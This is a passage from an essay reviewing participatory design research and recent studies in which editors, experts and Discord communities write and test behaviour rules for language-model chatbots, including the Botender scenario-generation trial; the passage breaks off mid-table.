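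Researchers invoke mutual learning more often than they measure it. Calvo, Cruickshank and Sclater (2022), in *Exploring mutual learning in co-design*, criticise the literature for linking it to design without specifying how the link works. They ran three projects in rural Scotland, with 15 workshops in total. In the first, on the Isle of Mull, 13 people from local organisations developed ways to involve more of their neighbours in community activities. The researchers concluded that participants had learned from one another, partly because some of them later began working together, but everyone they interviewed was unaware of how much they had learned. In the next project, the researchers handed out journals with questions and drawing tasks to make participants notice their learning.

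If people do not notice that they are learning, asking them about it afterwards is a poor test. Researchers could instead test, before and after a session, how well members predict a bot's replies and how well the person who writes the prompt predicts the members' judgments. Improvement on both sides would be evidence of mutual learning. The tradition also implies that the bot will be worse without mutual learning. This prediction fails if members who have learned nothing about language models, helped by a designer who has never read the forum, end up with a bot they like just as well.

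### Participation without independent knowledge and bargaining power changes little

According to Kensing, employees can participate only if they have the relevant information, can take an independent position on the problems, and have some part in making the decisions. Clement and colleagues found that the other projects they studied had also accepted these requirements, though less explicitly. At a Swedish locomotive repair shop, union representatives in management's project groups had little effect until the union carried out its own investigation.

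Taking part in a design project without support can leave users worse off. Bødker describes users who join with no time to investigate anything, no training, and often no right to call a meeting with their workmates. She considers them "trapped" when management then makes the decisions, because their presence commits them to the system and others take their words as the view of all users, although the other users never backed them. Some users defer to the designers without any pressure. One told the Swedish researcher Siv Friis that she was the expert, "so who are we to dispute your decisions".

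Even a system its users want may not last. In a Norwegian hospital, nurses and researchers built a pilot system for the nurses' daily work, and it ran until the computer crashed the following year. The nurses wanted it back, but the supplier did not repair the computer, although its contract required it to. Clement and colleagues attribute this partly to the nurses' weak position in the hospital and the project's isolation from senior staff.

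For bots, the prediction that little changes applies when members want something that the platform or the model provider does not. A community with no bargaining power can still write a better prompt, and its bot may improve the same evening. The prediction would be wrong if communities without knowledge or power of their own regularly won disputes with the platform or provider and kept their gains, or if well-informed and well-organised communities did no better than the rest.

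### People drop out if the work is dull or has no effect

Ackoff's three conditions are that the work makes a difference to the participants, that the results have a good chance of being carried out, and that the work is fun. Ehn regards the first two as political. They amount to a guarantee that others will take the participants' efforts seriously. He turned to games and role play to meet the third.

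Later research also suggests that keeping people interested is difficult. *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) lists the obstacles that researchers had reported. The most common was users' lack of motivation, reported in ten of 87 studies. The review also reproduces an older scale of involvement with a separate level, "symbolic involvement", for projects that ask for users' views and then ignore them.

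People may also leave because they have no time. A Canadian project for university secretaries had money to hire temporary staff while the secretaries attended meetings, but the Norwegian nurses had to keep up with their regular duties. Members of an online community give up their free time, so they may leave out of boredom sooner than the typographers did.

Ackoff's claim is more useful as a prediction that more people will leave when the work is dull or nothing comes of it, because a single dull but successful project would disprove the literal version. Volunteers who kept turning up for a tedious exercise whose results nobody used would count against this prediction. Researchers cannot learn much about it from short trials with paid participants, who have another reason to stay.

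### When there is no earlier craft

Ehn concedes that a focus on traditional skill "may be a hindrance to really revolutionary designs". Designers who want something radically new may need other skills and other users. He does not think this matters much in practice, because few designs are revolutionary, and people who have mastered a set of rules are best placed to extend them.

The German researcher Peter Mambrey helped a school and a local authority develop information systems in the 1980s, and was surprised to learn years later that his software was still running. But he called the result "conservative", because the users had copied their existing way of thinking into the new system.

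Ehn takes his remedy from the playwright Bertolt Brecht, who staged familiar events in unfamiliar ways so that audiences would stop taking them for granted. Ehn thinks designers can do the same with everyday work. The new idea still has to make sense in terms of what users already do, as the cardboard printer did to people who had used a proof machine.

Nobody has worked as a bot, but people have done some of the things bots do. Members can compare a bot that reminds people of the rules with moderators they have known, and many will have welcomed newcomers or pointed someone to an old thread themselves. Other behaviours have no close human precedent, such as answering every message within seconds or writing privately to each person in an argument at the same time. When members read concrete cases of these behaviours, they may be forming judgments rather than drawing on ones they already hold.

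If the theory is right, members should agree with one another, and with their own earlier answers, more often about tasks that people used to perform than about tasks that only a bot could perform. If there is no difference, existing skill probably affects their judgments less than Ehn supposed.

### Does involving users improve systems?

The six predictions concern how participation works. Researchers have also studied the simpler question of whether systems turn out better when users have a say, and have done so for more than half a century. The early results were discouraging. A review of 22 studies published between 1959 and 1981 found a positive effect in only 36% of them, and a follow-up review of 19 more studies, published up to 1992, found a positive effect in 37%.

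Bano and Zowghi searched for studies from 1980 to 2012 and found a more favourable result. According to the abstract of their 2014 manuscript, 52 of the 87 studies reported that involving users contributed to a system's success, 12 reported that it did harm, and 23 were inconclusive. Their earlier conference paper, *User involvement in software development and system success* (2013), divided the same number of studies into 59, 7 and 21, and the body of the 2014 manuscript still has these figures. The share of positive studies is therefore 60% or 68%, a difference that may arise because reviewers often have to judge what a study found.

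Counting studies this way gives a small experiment as much weight as a large survey. More than half of the 87 were surveys, which typically ask people how much they took part and how they feel about the system. People who like a system may remember having more influence on it than they had. Bano and Zowghi also found no convincing evidence about which stage of a project benefits most from involving users, or how much involvement is best.

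Abelein, Sharp and Paech (2013), in *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?*, report a much higher figure. Across 86 studies, they found 133 links between an aspect of user involvement and a measure of success, of which 123 (92%) were positive. However, they included only statistically significant correlations, which leaves out studies that found no clear effect, so the 92% cannot show how often involvement makes no difference.

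Most of these researchers also measured success by asking users whether they were satisfied. Fifty studies did this, while 17 looked at the quality of the system and eight at whether the project kept to its schedule and budget. The results on schedule and budget conflict, with correlations between participation and success ranging from −0.47 to 0.51. Abelein and colleagues consider the overall effect robust and encourage developers to involve users as much as possible, but their data support this best for satisfaction. Satisfaction matters, but the Scandinavian projects also aimed to give users power and help them learn, and users may be satisfied without gaining power or learning.

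Reviews of this kind cover user involvement ranging from interviews to full membership of the design team. There is less evidence about participatory design in particular. In *Evaluation in participatory design*, Bossen, Dindler and Iversen searched every paper from the field's main conference between 1990 and 2014, along with special issues of journals, for systematic evaluations. They found 143 papers and judged 66 of them relevant. Only 17 evaluated the tradition's central aims, which they list as mutual learning, empowerment, democracy and the quality of working life. These 17 generally gave few details of their methods.

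More recent work has often had no finished system to evaluate. Qi and Yu (2025), in *Participatory Design in Human-Computer Interaction*, examined 185 papers from the preceding ten years whose authors reported using participatory design. In 97, the researchers used it mainly to explore a problem or the range of possible designs. In 49, they used it to develop new solutions, and in the other 39, they studied participatory design itself.

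The favourable accounts of the classic projects come largely from the people who ran them. Clement and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind 25 project reports, received 15 replies and chose the ten most substantial. Those ten researchers said their original findings still held, but none had carried out an in-depth follow-up. Researchers also led the 17 evaluations that Bossen and colleagues analysed, so the people whom participation was meant to empower had little say in judging whether it had done so.

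## What happens when a workshop sets the standard for a language model?

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Aarhus University, makes the fullest case that the Scandinavian tradition applies to AI. Its more than forty authors include Bødker and Grønbæk, who developed cooperative prototyping at Aarhus in the 1980s. The paper deals mainly with systems that developers build on top of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt. The researchers think training such a model costs too much for any community to take a real part in it. A bot that follows a community's prompt falls within the paper's scope.

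They take five principles from the literature on participatory design:

- Mutual learning: this now includes learning how AI systems adapt to the people who use them.
- Future alternatives: people explore several possible developments and do not treat one as inevitable.
- Artifact ecologies: designers take account of the tools and habits that a new system will join.
- Empowerment and mediation: the system is an instrument for people's own activity, and should strengthen groups as well as individuals.
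- Emancipatory practices and democracy: design involves groups with conflicting interests, and should give a say to those who usually lack one.

They add four design challenges, drawn from recurring problems in their own research. "Specialization" means that people who aren't experts find a model's behaviour hard to predict or contest, because developers steer it indirectly through data, prompts and feedback. "Emergent system behavior" means that replies vary and sometimes surprise everyone, so a community has to keep deciding what is acceptable. The other two concern how much work to automate and data that pass through many services out of the user's sight.

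Elmqvist and colleagues describe themselves as adherents of the tradition. They illustrate the framework with five cases that at least one of them already knew, and call the purpose of the cases "analytical rather than empirical". Later in the paper, however, they write that the cases offer evidence that participation produces better outcomes. Cases chosen this way, with nothing to compare them with, can't support that claim.

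In several cases, participants had more influence on the parts of the system around the model than on the model itself. Quality inspectors at the toy maker LEGO rejected augmented-reality glasses and helped arrive at a display built into the table, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods. Farmers' reactions led a weather company to redraw its forecast maps. In another case, school students came closer to shaping a model's behaviour by labelling the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales for use as training data.

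### An encyclopedia's editors

Simon Enni and Karl-Emil Bilstrup, who co-wrote the framework, later worked with colleagues on *Editorial Alignment* (2026), a study in which workshop participants wrote the standard for a model's replies. The team worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that was building a chat interface to its articles. Editors normally check an article before it appears, but they cannot check replies that a model writes on demand, so they have to state in advance what a good reply looks like.

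Before the workshops, the project had decided that the system would base its replies on the encyclopedia's own articles, would not try to answer questions outside the encyclopedia's domain, and would prioritise the most relevant material over complete coverage. The editors were to set a standard for how the system wrote within those limits.

The first workshop, in late 2025, followed Jungk and Müllert's future workshop format. Four senior editors, a project manager and a researcher took part. The editors all helped to train new colleagues, so they had practice in explaining the house style. They worried most about the sources, because some articles were outdated or contradicted one another. They also found the prototype's formal tone unsuitable for its main users, young people and others without an academic background. The group agreed to filter and weight sources by quality and age, and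 to redesign the tone for younger readers. The editors evidently had a tone in mind, but nobody could yet put it in a form the system could follow without an editor checking every reply.

The second workshop took place in spring 2026, again with four senior editors, three of them from the first. The same project manager attended, with two researchers. It had five stages:

1. Before the meeting, the editors received 20 questions that real users had put to a public prototype, with its replies. Each editor chose three and edited them as they would any other text.
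2. At the meeting, the editors presented their changes. Together with the organisers, they turned them into a running list of values, good practices and limits, including some that contradicted each other.
3. The group resolved the contradictions, or decided which entry should take priority and when.
4. The researchers presented new replies, written to provoke. The editors had to justify every change by pointing to an entry on the list. If no entry covered it, they had to revise the list.
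5. The group ranked the entries by their value and by the effort needed to implement them.

The fourth stage is a useful way to test a behaviour specification, because it exposes judgments that the written rules do not yet cover.

In the first half of the meeting, the editors talked mostly about content and structure. One objected that a reply about a dialect did not explain its central terms. Another found that a reply about a form of neurodivergence was accurate but left out information readers needed, and so could reinforce an existing prejudice.

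The second half was about tone. The researchers had used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write four replies in different styles: a plain factual assistant, a popular-science storyteller, a friendly helper for middle-school pupils, and a social-media personality with emojis. The editors thought the replies contained the right information but reacted strongly against the style. One said that "when you start trying to crawl into the reader's head", you are on shaky ground.

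The resulting standard has five values: respect the reader's time, provide context, present material in a way that teaches, do not talk down to people, and keep a neutral tone. Twelve rules put these into practice. The system should open with a summary, show how it understood the question, and save the details for later. It should define key concepts, use simple language, and give the time and place of historical facts. Examples may come only from the encyclopedia's articles, and the existing style guide still applies to matters such as abbreviations. The other four rules prohibit value judgments or emotion, addressing the reader, making assumptions about the reader, and using figurative or narrative language.

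### From a correction to an instruction

One user asked about train departures for a journey within a city. The prototype described the geography and history of the stations before mentioning that an encyclopedia was a poor place to ask. The editors wanted such a reply to start with its conclusion, in this case that the system could not help, and perhaps where to look instead. They wrote a rule that replies should open with a paragraph summarising the answer and the key points.

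The project then changed the format of the replies. Each now begins with a summary, followed by an optional note on how the system interpreted the question and a longer section for readers who want more. Enni and colleagues name two techniques, context engineering and constrained generation. Context engineering means choosing what text the model receives along with the question. Constrained generation means that the surrounding program restricts the form of the output, for example by requiring certain fields in a fixed order. They do not print the instructions, but a simple version might read: "In the field 'summary', give the answer and the main points in at most three sentences. Put all further explanation in the field 'details'."

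Some of the editors' judgment was lost at each step:

- Choosing the examples. Four editors with three replies each could cover at most 12 of the 20, and they picked the ones they wanted to work on. A fault that nobody noticed at first glance could have gone uncorrected.
- Writing the rule. The editors knew that the history of the stations was irrelevant to someone trying to catch a train. The rule asks for key points and leaves the model to work out what they are.
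- Writing the instruction. A program can check that a summary is present, but it can't easily check that the summary contains the right conclusion. The project also started with rules that were both important to the editors and easy to implement with the available techniques, so harder rules had to wait.
- Producing the reply. A model can follow a format and still write a bad summary. Enni and colleagues report no test of the new replies against the standard.

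No rule in the standard covers the correction about neurodivergence. The editors agreed that it would be a serious problem if the chatbot strengthened a prejudice, and one said that a reply that avoided this would have to be longer and more complex. The standard lists providing context as a general value, but the only rule that mentions context is about the time and place of historical facts, so a developer could implement all twelve rules without fixing this fault. The standard also has no rule about outdated articles, which had been the editors' main concern in the first workshop.

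The objection to chatty replies survived better. It became a rule against addressing the reader, and then an impersonal third-person format. Anyone can check whether a reply contains the word "you", but the rule is only a rough substitute for the editors' judgment, since "even small children can grasp this idea" addresses nobody and is still condescending. The project found it easier to pass on knowledge that can be stated, such as the height of a mountain in Ehn's example, than knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as the sound of a clarinet.

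### What the concrete replies brought out

Style had come up in the first workshop and again in the first half of the second, but the editors stated several of their limits only when they saw replies that broke them. This weakly supports the predictions that rules written in the abstract miss things people care about, and that concrete cases bring them out. The support is weak because the first workshop was meant to create a shared vision, and nobody had asked the editors for exact rules. They had also spent much longer on the problem by the time they saw the provocative replies.

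The researchers' choice of provocations probably influenced the standard too. They showed the editors a storyteller and a chummy helper for pupils, and the editors banned narrative language and direct address. Schauer objects to judge-made rules because a striking case can lead people to write a rule that is too broad, and his objection applies here. A ban on all figurative language excludes the comparison that would help a reader understand an electric current. To find out whether the rules are too broad, the editors would have to apply them to a set of ordinary questions.

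The editors' views also seem to have shifted between the workshops. In the first, they wanted a tone that suited younger readers. In the second, they wrote rules close to those for encyclopedia articles, and one editor said it was fine to "require our reader put in some work". Enni and colleagues see this conservatism as a central finding because they think it shows what the institution values. But habit would explain it equally well. The editors knew how to write articles and may have applied those skills to a medium they suit less well, much as the users in Mambrey's projects did.

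Readers could have helped settle this, but none took part. The encyclopedia's managers regard trustworthiness as essential, but they give accessibility at least as much weight and would accept a less formal style. Enni and colleagues suggest that the editors' rules should set the outer limits within which managers, designers and users can look for a style that works. A strict ban on addressing the reader leaves them little room for a conversational style.

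### When participants can try their rules on a model

The encyclopedia's editors corrected finished replies, and the changes to the system came after the workshop. In *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), participants in a second study could change a rule and see a new reply within the session. The idea came from an earlier series of 19 online workshops, held with OpenAI between January and April 2024. In those workshops, nine mental health experts drafted rules for how a model should respond to people in distress, but could not see a model follow them. One expert pointed out that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The experts also spent a lot of time on wording, and their discussions became richer when they had example conversations to look at.

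Feng and colleagues then built PolicyPad, a shared document with a language model attached. The group's rules go into the model's prompt. Participants can generate new replies to the example conversations, or continue a conversation to see whether the rules still work. They can also rewrite a reply together. A second model then compares the new version with the existing rules and proposes another rule.

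Twenty-two experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, tried the tool in eight small groups. They wrote some rules that an outsider would probably not have thought of. One group of lawyers decided that the model should answer questions about what a person can do, but refer the person to a lawyer for questions about what they should do.

The groups accepted every rule that the second model proposed, but this does not show that the rules captured what the experts meant. One participant liked the proposals "even if they weren't necessarily dead on", because they led to other ideas. A single correction fits many rules, which is the difficulty Wittgenstein's teacher has with his pupil. Suppose the lawyers delete the sentence "You should sue your landlord." They may object to any recommendation, or only to one made before the model knows which country's law applies. If a model guesses the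 reason and everyone agrees quickly, the group may never discuss it. Feng and colleagues observed that participants rarely challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness.

Each group also used a simpler version of the tool, and had 25 minutes to draft rules with each. The groups wrote 40 novel rules in PolicyPad (51.9% of the rules written there) and 10 in the simpler version (18.2%). A rule counted as novel if it was absent from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles for their models and from rules that lawyers had produced in an earlier study. A language model screened the rules first, and two of the researchers judged the rest. The two often disagreed at first, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

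A novel rule is not necessarily a good one. When the experts rated another group's rules, they found those from both versions about equally important and agreed with them to about the same extent. Because both versions let participants try their rules on a model, the comparison can only show the effect of PolicyPad's example conversations and other aids, not how much testing the rules helped.

The therapists carried over techniques from their own practice, such as rephrasing what a client has said. But some of the lawyers doubted that their professional rules should apply to a machine, and one suggested dropping the guideline that asked them to follow real-world practice. People with experience in a job similar to the bot's may therefore not want the bot to do the job their way.

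### Workshops without a system to correct

*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) reports on two workshops held in Southampton, England, in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers wanted to know what members of the public hoped for from future AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks for them. Eight people came to the first workshop and six to the second, including students, retirees, journalists and priests. They built models from Lego, modelling clay and scrap paper, and completed stories about waking up to find that their agent had done something extraordinary or awful.

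The project's design workbook, CCAIS's *AI Otherwise*, describes a cat-like companion that one participant designed for people who find it hard to talk to others, and another participant's device that releases scents to make food more enjoyable. In one of the awful stories, the agent cooks the rubbish instead of taking it out.

These models and stories show what people wish for and fear, but they give a developer little to put in a prompt. Everyone agrees that an agent should not cook the rubbish, but it is harder to decide, for example, whether the cat-like companion should encourage a lonely owner to call a friend. Comparing possible replies might have made the participants take a position, but they had none to compare. Some comments came closer to a requirement, such as when one participant wanted to know how the company would store and protect people's data.

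Schneiders and colleagues held a third workshop with 43 people from government, industry, research and charities, who estimated when each idea might become possible and what it would require. The researchers describe turning participants' ideas into working systems as an unsolved challenge. Each workshop had new participants, so the people who built the models were not there to explain them or object to a misreading. At the Danish local authority, the caseworkers from the future workshop also tried the prototypes and could correct the designers.

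People who already use a model can start from replies that went wrong. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers to keep a diary of such replies for two weeks before a workshop. They recorded unexpected answers, failed tasks and social missteps more often than violations of abstract ethical principles. They then imagined ways to steer a model, such as sliders and maps, and some preferred not to use a model at all for certain purposes. The workshops did not change a model, but a community that already has a bot could easily collect cases through diaries like these.

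*Designing Around Stigma* (2026) follows workshop results through to everyday use. Participants tried ChatGPT on a researcher's phone and discussed menstrual health, including whether to avoid certain foods. The researchers then built a WhatsApp chatbot that could handle Urdu in Latin letters mixed with English. They gave it a persona and locally checked information, revised it after a one-week pilot, and had 13 people use it for two weeks. The persona is the part closest to a behaviour specification, and the researchers wrote it themselves from the discussions.

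### How far the evidence reaches

| Study | Participants | What they produced | What reached a model | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enni and colleagues | Four senior editors in each workshop, three of them in both | Five values and twelve rules | A new format for replies, based on the rules | No reported test against the standard |
| Feng and colleagues | 22 experts in mental health and law | Written rules | The rules, as part of the prompt | Participants tried the model and rated other groups' rules |
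| Schneiders and colleagues | 14 members of the public, then 43 people from various sectors | Craft models and stories | Nothing | The 43 judged whether the ideas were feasible |
| Arzberger and colleagues | 12 researchers | Diaries and imagined controls | Nothing | None |
| *Designing Around Stigma* | Workshop participants, then 13 users | Discussions and reactions to ChatGPT | A persona, language handling and a body of information | Two weeks of use, then interviews |

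Only five different editors took part in the encyclopedia's two workshops, and a sixth might have defended the storyteller. UTOPIA involved just as few union members, but an organisation backed them.

Sharing a profession also made the task easier. Feng and colleagues suspect that common training explains why their experts rated each other's rules so highly. The encyclopedia's editors could settle a whole set of questions by referring to their style guide, which they had agreed on long before and which a developer could give to the model. The members of a cycling forum have no such guide and may disagree about things that colleagues take for granted. The editorial study is therefore better evidence about a bot that represents an institution than about one that has to work with a mixed group of volunteers.

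The researchers also helped produce the results they reported. Enni or one of his co-authors facilitated both editorial workshops, and the researchers at the second wrote the provocative replies and helped to formulate the rules. They did send their summaries to the participants afterwards. In the PolicyPad study, the first author prepared the example conversations, facilitated every session and analysed the transcripts. Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge that their introductory talk on AI may have influenced participants.

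An outside researcher could test the editorial standard fairly cheaply by collecting new questions from users, having the system answer each one with and without the standard, and removing any differences in layout that reveal the version. Editors who attended neither workshop would then correct the replies without knowing which were which. If they made fewer corrections to the replies written under the standard, the standard would have passed on some of the workshop editors' judgment. Readers could also report which of the replies they understood.

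## How do online communities specify a bot through generated scenarios, and what did the trial find?

Before the meeting, researchers had prepared provocative replies for the encyclopedia's editors to react to. A community that changes its bot every week has nobody to do this work. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) present a system where a language model invents situations and members judge the bot's responses. They tried it on Discord, a chat platform where each community has its own server, divided into channels.

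Outsiders design most of the tools that online communities use, a situation the Nordic unions would have recognised. Communities usually install ready-made bots with few settings, and developers who take requests often know too little about a community to understand its requests. Where a few members can program, the others have little say in what those members build. On Wikipedia, for example, volunteers who could program wrote bots to undo vandalism, and the bots also discouraged newcomers.

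The researchers took their method from law, public policy and content moderation rather than from Scandinavian design. They mention the philosopher John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Cases are most useful when a judgment conflicts with a principle or when people disagree. This approach resembles the common-law reasoning that Ehn found in Polanyi. Botender generates the cases, whereas members wrote their own in PolicyCraft, an earlier system by some of the same researchers.

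### How beginners write and test prompts

People can write prompts without AI training, but Kuo and colleagues cite research by J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Hari Subramonyam and others in which those who did repeatedly ran into the same problems. They tended to edit a prompt until the bot handled the one situation they had in mind, without checking how each edit affected other situations, including ones that had worked before. Some prompts were too vague for the model to distinguish between situations that needed different replies, while others fitted a single situation so closely that they worked for little else.

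Training does not necessarily change these habits. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 87 educators in higher education who had taken lessons on writing prompts and evaluating replies. The educators then built 214 chatbots, mostly for students. The builders of 27 bots never edited the template. All the other prompts included something the bot should do, but 29% of them included none of the limitations the researchers looked for, such as a restriction on the bot's scope. Builders repeatedly tested and refined only 30 of the 214 bots.

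Xiao and colleagues also had records of the conversations that other people later held with the bots. The builders had mostly tested routine questions, and their tests did not cover 74% of the adversarial use (roughly attempts to misuse a bot). A language model classified the 17,407 messages and a researcher checked only a sample, so the exact percentage is less certain than the general finding that the tests missed most adversarial use.

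These educators built their bots individually. A group may think of more situations than one person does, but its members also have to agree on what the bot should do in them.

### From a proposal to a working task

A Botender bot has a list of tasks. Each task has a trigger (when the bot should act) and an action (what it should do). On one server, for fans of an indie band, the bot suggested some "night cheese" to anyone who mentioned being bored or hungry.

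When someone posts a message, a language model compares it with all the triggers and picks the most relevant task, or none. The model then receives the action for that task and writes a reply. Both steps use the message and the channel name, but no earlier messages.

Members create and change tasks on a website linked to their server:

1. A member proposes a change, with a title, a short description and usually a first version of the trigger and action. Botender announces the proposal on the server and opens a discussion thread for it.
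2. The proposal page shows five generated scenarios. Each has a channel name, a message that someone might post there, and the bot's reply, if it gives one.
3. Members give the replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Voting on a scenario saves it, and others can then vote on it too. Counters show how many saved cases have a majority in favour, a majority against or a tie. Members can also enter cases of their own.
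4. Any member with access can edit the trigger or action. Before saving the edit, the member has to press a button that reruns all the saved cases with the new wording and generates new scenarios, and then vote on at least one case.
5. Members vote on whether to deploy the proposal, again after voting on at least one saved case. By default, three upvotes are enough for someone to put the change into effect.

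The compulsory votes are meant to make people look at what the bot does, because they might otherwise approve a prompt after reading only its wording. But one vote is a low requirement, since a member can rate the first scenario and ignore the other four.

The threshold of three upvotes also means unanimity in a group of three, half the members in a group of six, and less than 1% of a server with 429 members. A community can change this threshold. Members can vote against a proposal, but Kuo and colleagues describe no number of downvotes that would block it.

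### How Botender generates a scenario

Botender checks a task for ambiguous wording, wording that is too narrow, and side effects on the community. Each kind of flaw has its own three-step pipeline. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 performed every step. A detector picks out a phrase in the trigger or action that might cause trouble. A generator writes a message that should expose the problem, and Botender runs the bot on that message to get a real reply. An evaluator then reviews the whole case and discards it if the problem isn't visible.

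One group, friends who mostly played games together, deployed a task called "Woah, easy now". Its trigger was "Detect angry or aggressive language", and its action was for the bot to act like an old-time southern cowboy calming his horse. The scenarios below illustrate how the pipelines could handle this task and do not come from the study.

In the ambiguity pipeline, the detector might pick "aggressive language", because people could disagree about whether it includes friendly boasting. The generator then writes a message for one of the server's channels, such as "I'm going to wipe the floor with all of you tonight" in #gaming. Suppose the bot replies in character and tells the player to settle down. The evaluator checks whether an ordinary reader would notice the ambiguity from the channel, the message and the reply alone. It would probably keep this case, since some of the friends would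 find the reply funny and others tiresome.

The pipeline for narrow wording first infers a broader goal, which here might be to stop arguments from getting worse. The detector then looks for words that exclude situations within that goal. For example, someone who writes "Fine. Plan the trip without me, you clearly don't need me" is upset but has used no aggressive words. If the bot stays silent, the evaluator can keep the case as an example of what the trigger misses. If the model recognises the anger and the bot replies, the evaluator should discard the case because it no longer shows a gap.

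The detector checks for side effects using a list of four things a bot can damage: people's willingness to contribute, their commitment to the group, the fairness of its rules, and its welcome to newcomers. For example, it might flag a cowboy bot that replies "Whoa there" when a member writes, "My landlord kept my deposit and I'm so angry I could cry." The reply treats a real problem as a joke, and the member may not confide in the group again.

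Finally, a selector chooses the five cases most likely to make people reconsider the prompt from those that passed. It avoids near-duplicates but doesn't have to include all three kinds of flaw. Its instructions are to prioritise how thought-provoking a case is, whether or not the bot's reply is correct. Members therefore cannot tell from the five scenarios how often the bot will go wrong, since even a task that works well nearly all the time could produce five awkward cases.

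Suppose three of the five friends give the reply about the landlord a thumbs down, and they split two against two over the boast. One of them changes the trigger to "when a member directs angry or aggressive language at another member". On the rerun, the bot no longer answers the message about the landlord, but it still answers the boast, which is directed at other members. Another friend adds "except in #gaming". The bot then stops answering the boast, but it will also ignore a cruel insult in #gaming. The friends will see this in the rerun only if someone has saved a case like it.

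Rerunning saved cases is regression testing, a standard software practice of repeating old tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Because a language model's replies vary, a saved case can look fine on a single rerun even if the edit didn't fix the problem.

The generator had very little information about the communities it wrote for. It received the list of channels and a description of the server, which each group could replace with its own. No group changed the default, which described a friendly place for people with "something in common". Apart from the channel names and the wording of the task, the model had the same information about the band's fans as about a university research lab. Its messages may also have been too tidy. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a project on how AI systems handle human rights in everyday situations, tried using models to write its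 test messages and found them more explicit and less natural than those written by people.

### The comparison with ordinary test cases

Before the field trial, the researchers checked whether Botender's scenarios, which they call case-based provocations, were more useful than ordinary test cases. They surveyed 90 paid participants with experience of online communities. Each person read one of nine bot prompts and two sets of five scenarios, without knowing where either set came from. Botender's full process had produced one set. The other came from a model that was given the same information about the bot and the community and asked only for five realistic test cases.

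Under one prompt, the bot had to ask for a spoiler warning whenever someone gave away the plot of a film, anime or TV show without using spoiler tags. In a standard case, a user revealed that the main character dies, and the bot correctly asked for a warning. The provocations were harder to judge. One user mentioned something that the film's trailer had already shown, and the bot asked for a warning. Another began a message with "Spoilers ahead", and the bot still asked for the exact form of warning given in the prompt. When a third gave away the result of a football final, the bot did not respond. The people who wrote the prompt would have to decide whether trailers and sports results count as spoilers, and whether any clear warning is enough.

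Another prompt had the bot summarise event announcements by giving only the name, time and place. In one provocation, a woman named Sarah introduced herself, invited everyone to a shared lunch in a park and asked them to tell her about any allergies. The bot followed its instructions exactly, giving only the event, the time and the park, but this left out her introduction and her request about allergies.

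When asked which set revealed more ways to improve the prompt, 58 of the 90 people chose the provocations. The other 32 chose the standard cases or saw no difference. People also rated each scenario separately. They agreed more strongly that the provocations revealed a way to improve the instructions, with an average rating of 4.1 against 3.5 for the standard cases. They also agreed more strongly that people might have different opinions about the bot's replies to the provocations, with an average of 3.9 against 3.2. Both differences are statistically significant, but Kuo and colleagues call them small.

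One reason may be that ordinary cases also expose faults. In the standard set for the spoiler prompt, a user called a plot twist "wild" without revealing it, and the bot still asked for a warning. One of the provocations showed almost the same thing.

The choice of prompts also favoured Botender. The researchers picked three prompts with ambiguous wording, three with narrow wording and three that could have side effects. Botender's pipelines are designed to detect these flaws. Prompts with other faults might have produced a smaller difference or none.

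Botender had instructions to look for flaws, discarded weak cases after seeing the bot's replies, and selected the best of the rest. The comparison method did none of these things, so the study cannot show which step made the difference. A single request for "five cases that would make people argue" might do nearly as well with much less computation.

The researchers also measured disagreement indirectly, by asking people whether others might disagree about a reply instead of having them judge it themselves. Ten people saw each set, so the researchers could have collected ten verdicts on every reply and counted how often they differed.

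### Five days on six servers

For the field study, the researchers recruited 31 people from six servers through social media, flyers and word of mouth. The participants in each group knew one another well, and all were active members or administrators. After an introductory session, they used Botender on their own servers for five days.

| Server | Participants | Members | Proposals | Saved cases | Deployed tasks |
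|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 5 | 5 | 32 | 166 | 18 |
| Fans of an indie band | 3 | 17 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| University research lab | 6 | 27 | 23 | 204 | 10 |
| Offshoot of a larger gaming community | 6 | 50 | 37 | 183 | 17 |
| Friends who play games | 5 | 66 | 28 | 165 | 16 |
| Student hackathon organisation | 6 | 429 | 14 | 68 | 4 |
| Total | 31 | 594 | 137 | 800 | 69 |

Five of the 69 tasks were a greeting that comes with Botender, and the groups made or adapted the other 64. Many of these were jokes. The close friends had the bot post a picture of a sideways glance whenever someone said something suspicious. Some members of the gaming offshoot liked to write in the voices of their dogs, and its bot praised or scolded them as if they were dogs. Other tasks were practical, such as telling people how to get into the research lab or where to buy the band's records.

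Some of the deployed wording seems to come from seeing the bot respond when it shouldn't. The lab's task for sharing meeting locations applies "only" when someone asks where a meeting is, and "not" when someone asks for the Zoom link. The gaming offshoot's task against insults excludes remarks about people who aren't on the server. The researchers did not trace how individual tasks changed, so it is uncertain whether a scenario led to either exception.

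Other deployed tasks contained the kind of ambiguous wording that Botender is supposed to catch. Kuo and colleagues use "inappropriate language" as their example of an ambiguous phrase, yet the research lab deployed a task that applies when "someone says something offensive or inappropriate". The cowboy task is just as vague. The members may have seen difficult scenarios and accepted the results, which is reasonable for a joke among friends, or they may have approved the tasks without much thought.

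Each time participants edited a proposal, they had to say why, and they could give more than one reason. They attributed 59% of edits to specific cases and 37% to general issues that they or someone else had raised. The system had shown them cases and made them vote on at least one shortly before, so they were likely to have cases in mind.

Of the 800 saved cases, 95% came from the generator and participants entered the rest by hand. This shows that people used the generated scenarios, but it is weaker evidence of their quality, because saving one took a single click, the system required at least one vote before every edit, and writing a case took more effort. One participant said the generator often made manual test cases unnecessary.

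After the five days, participants rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
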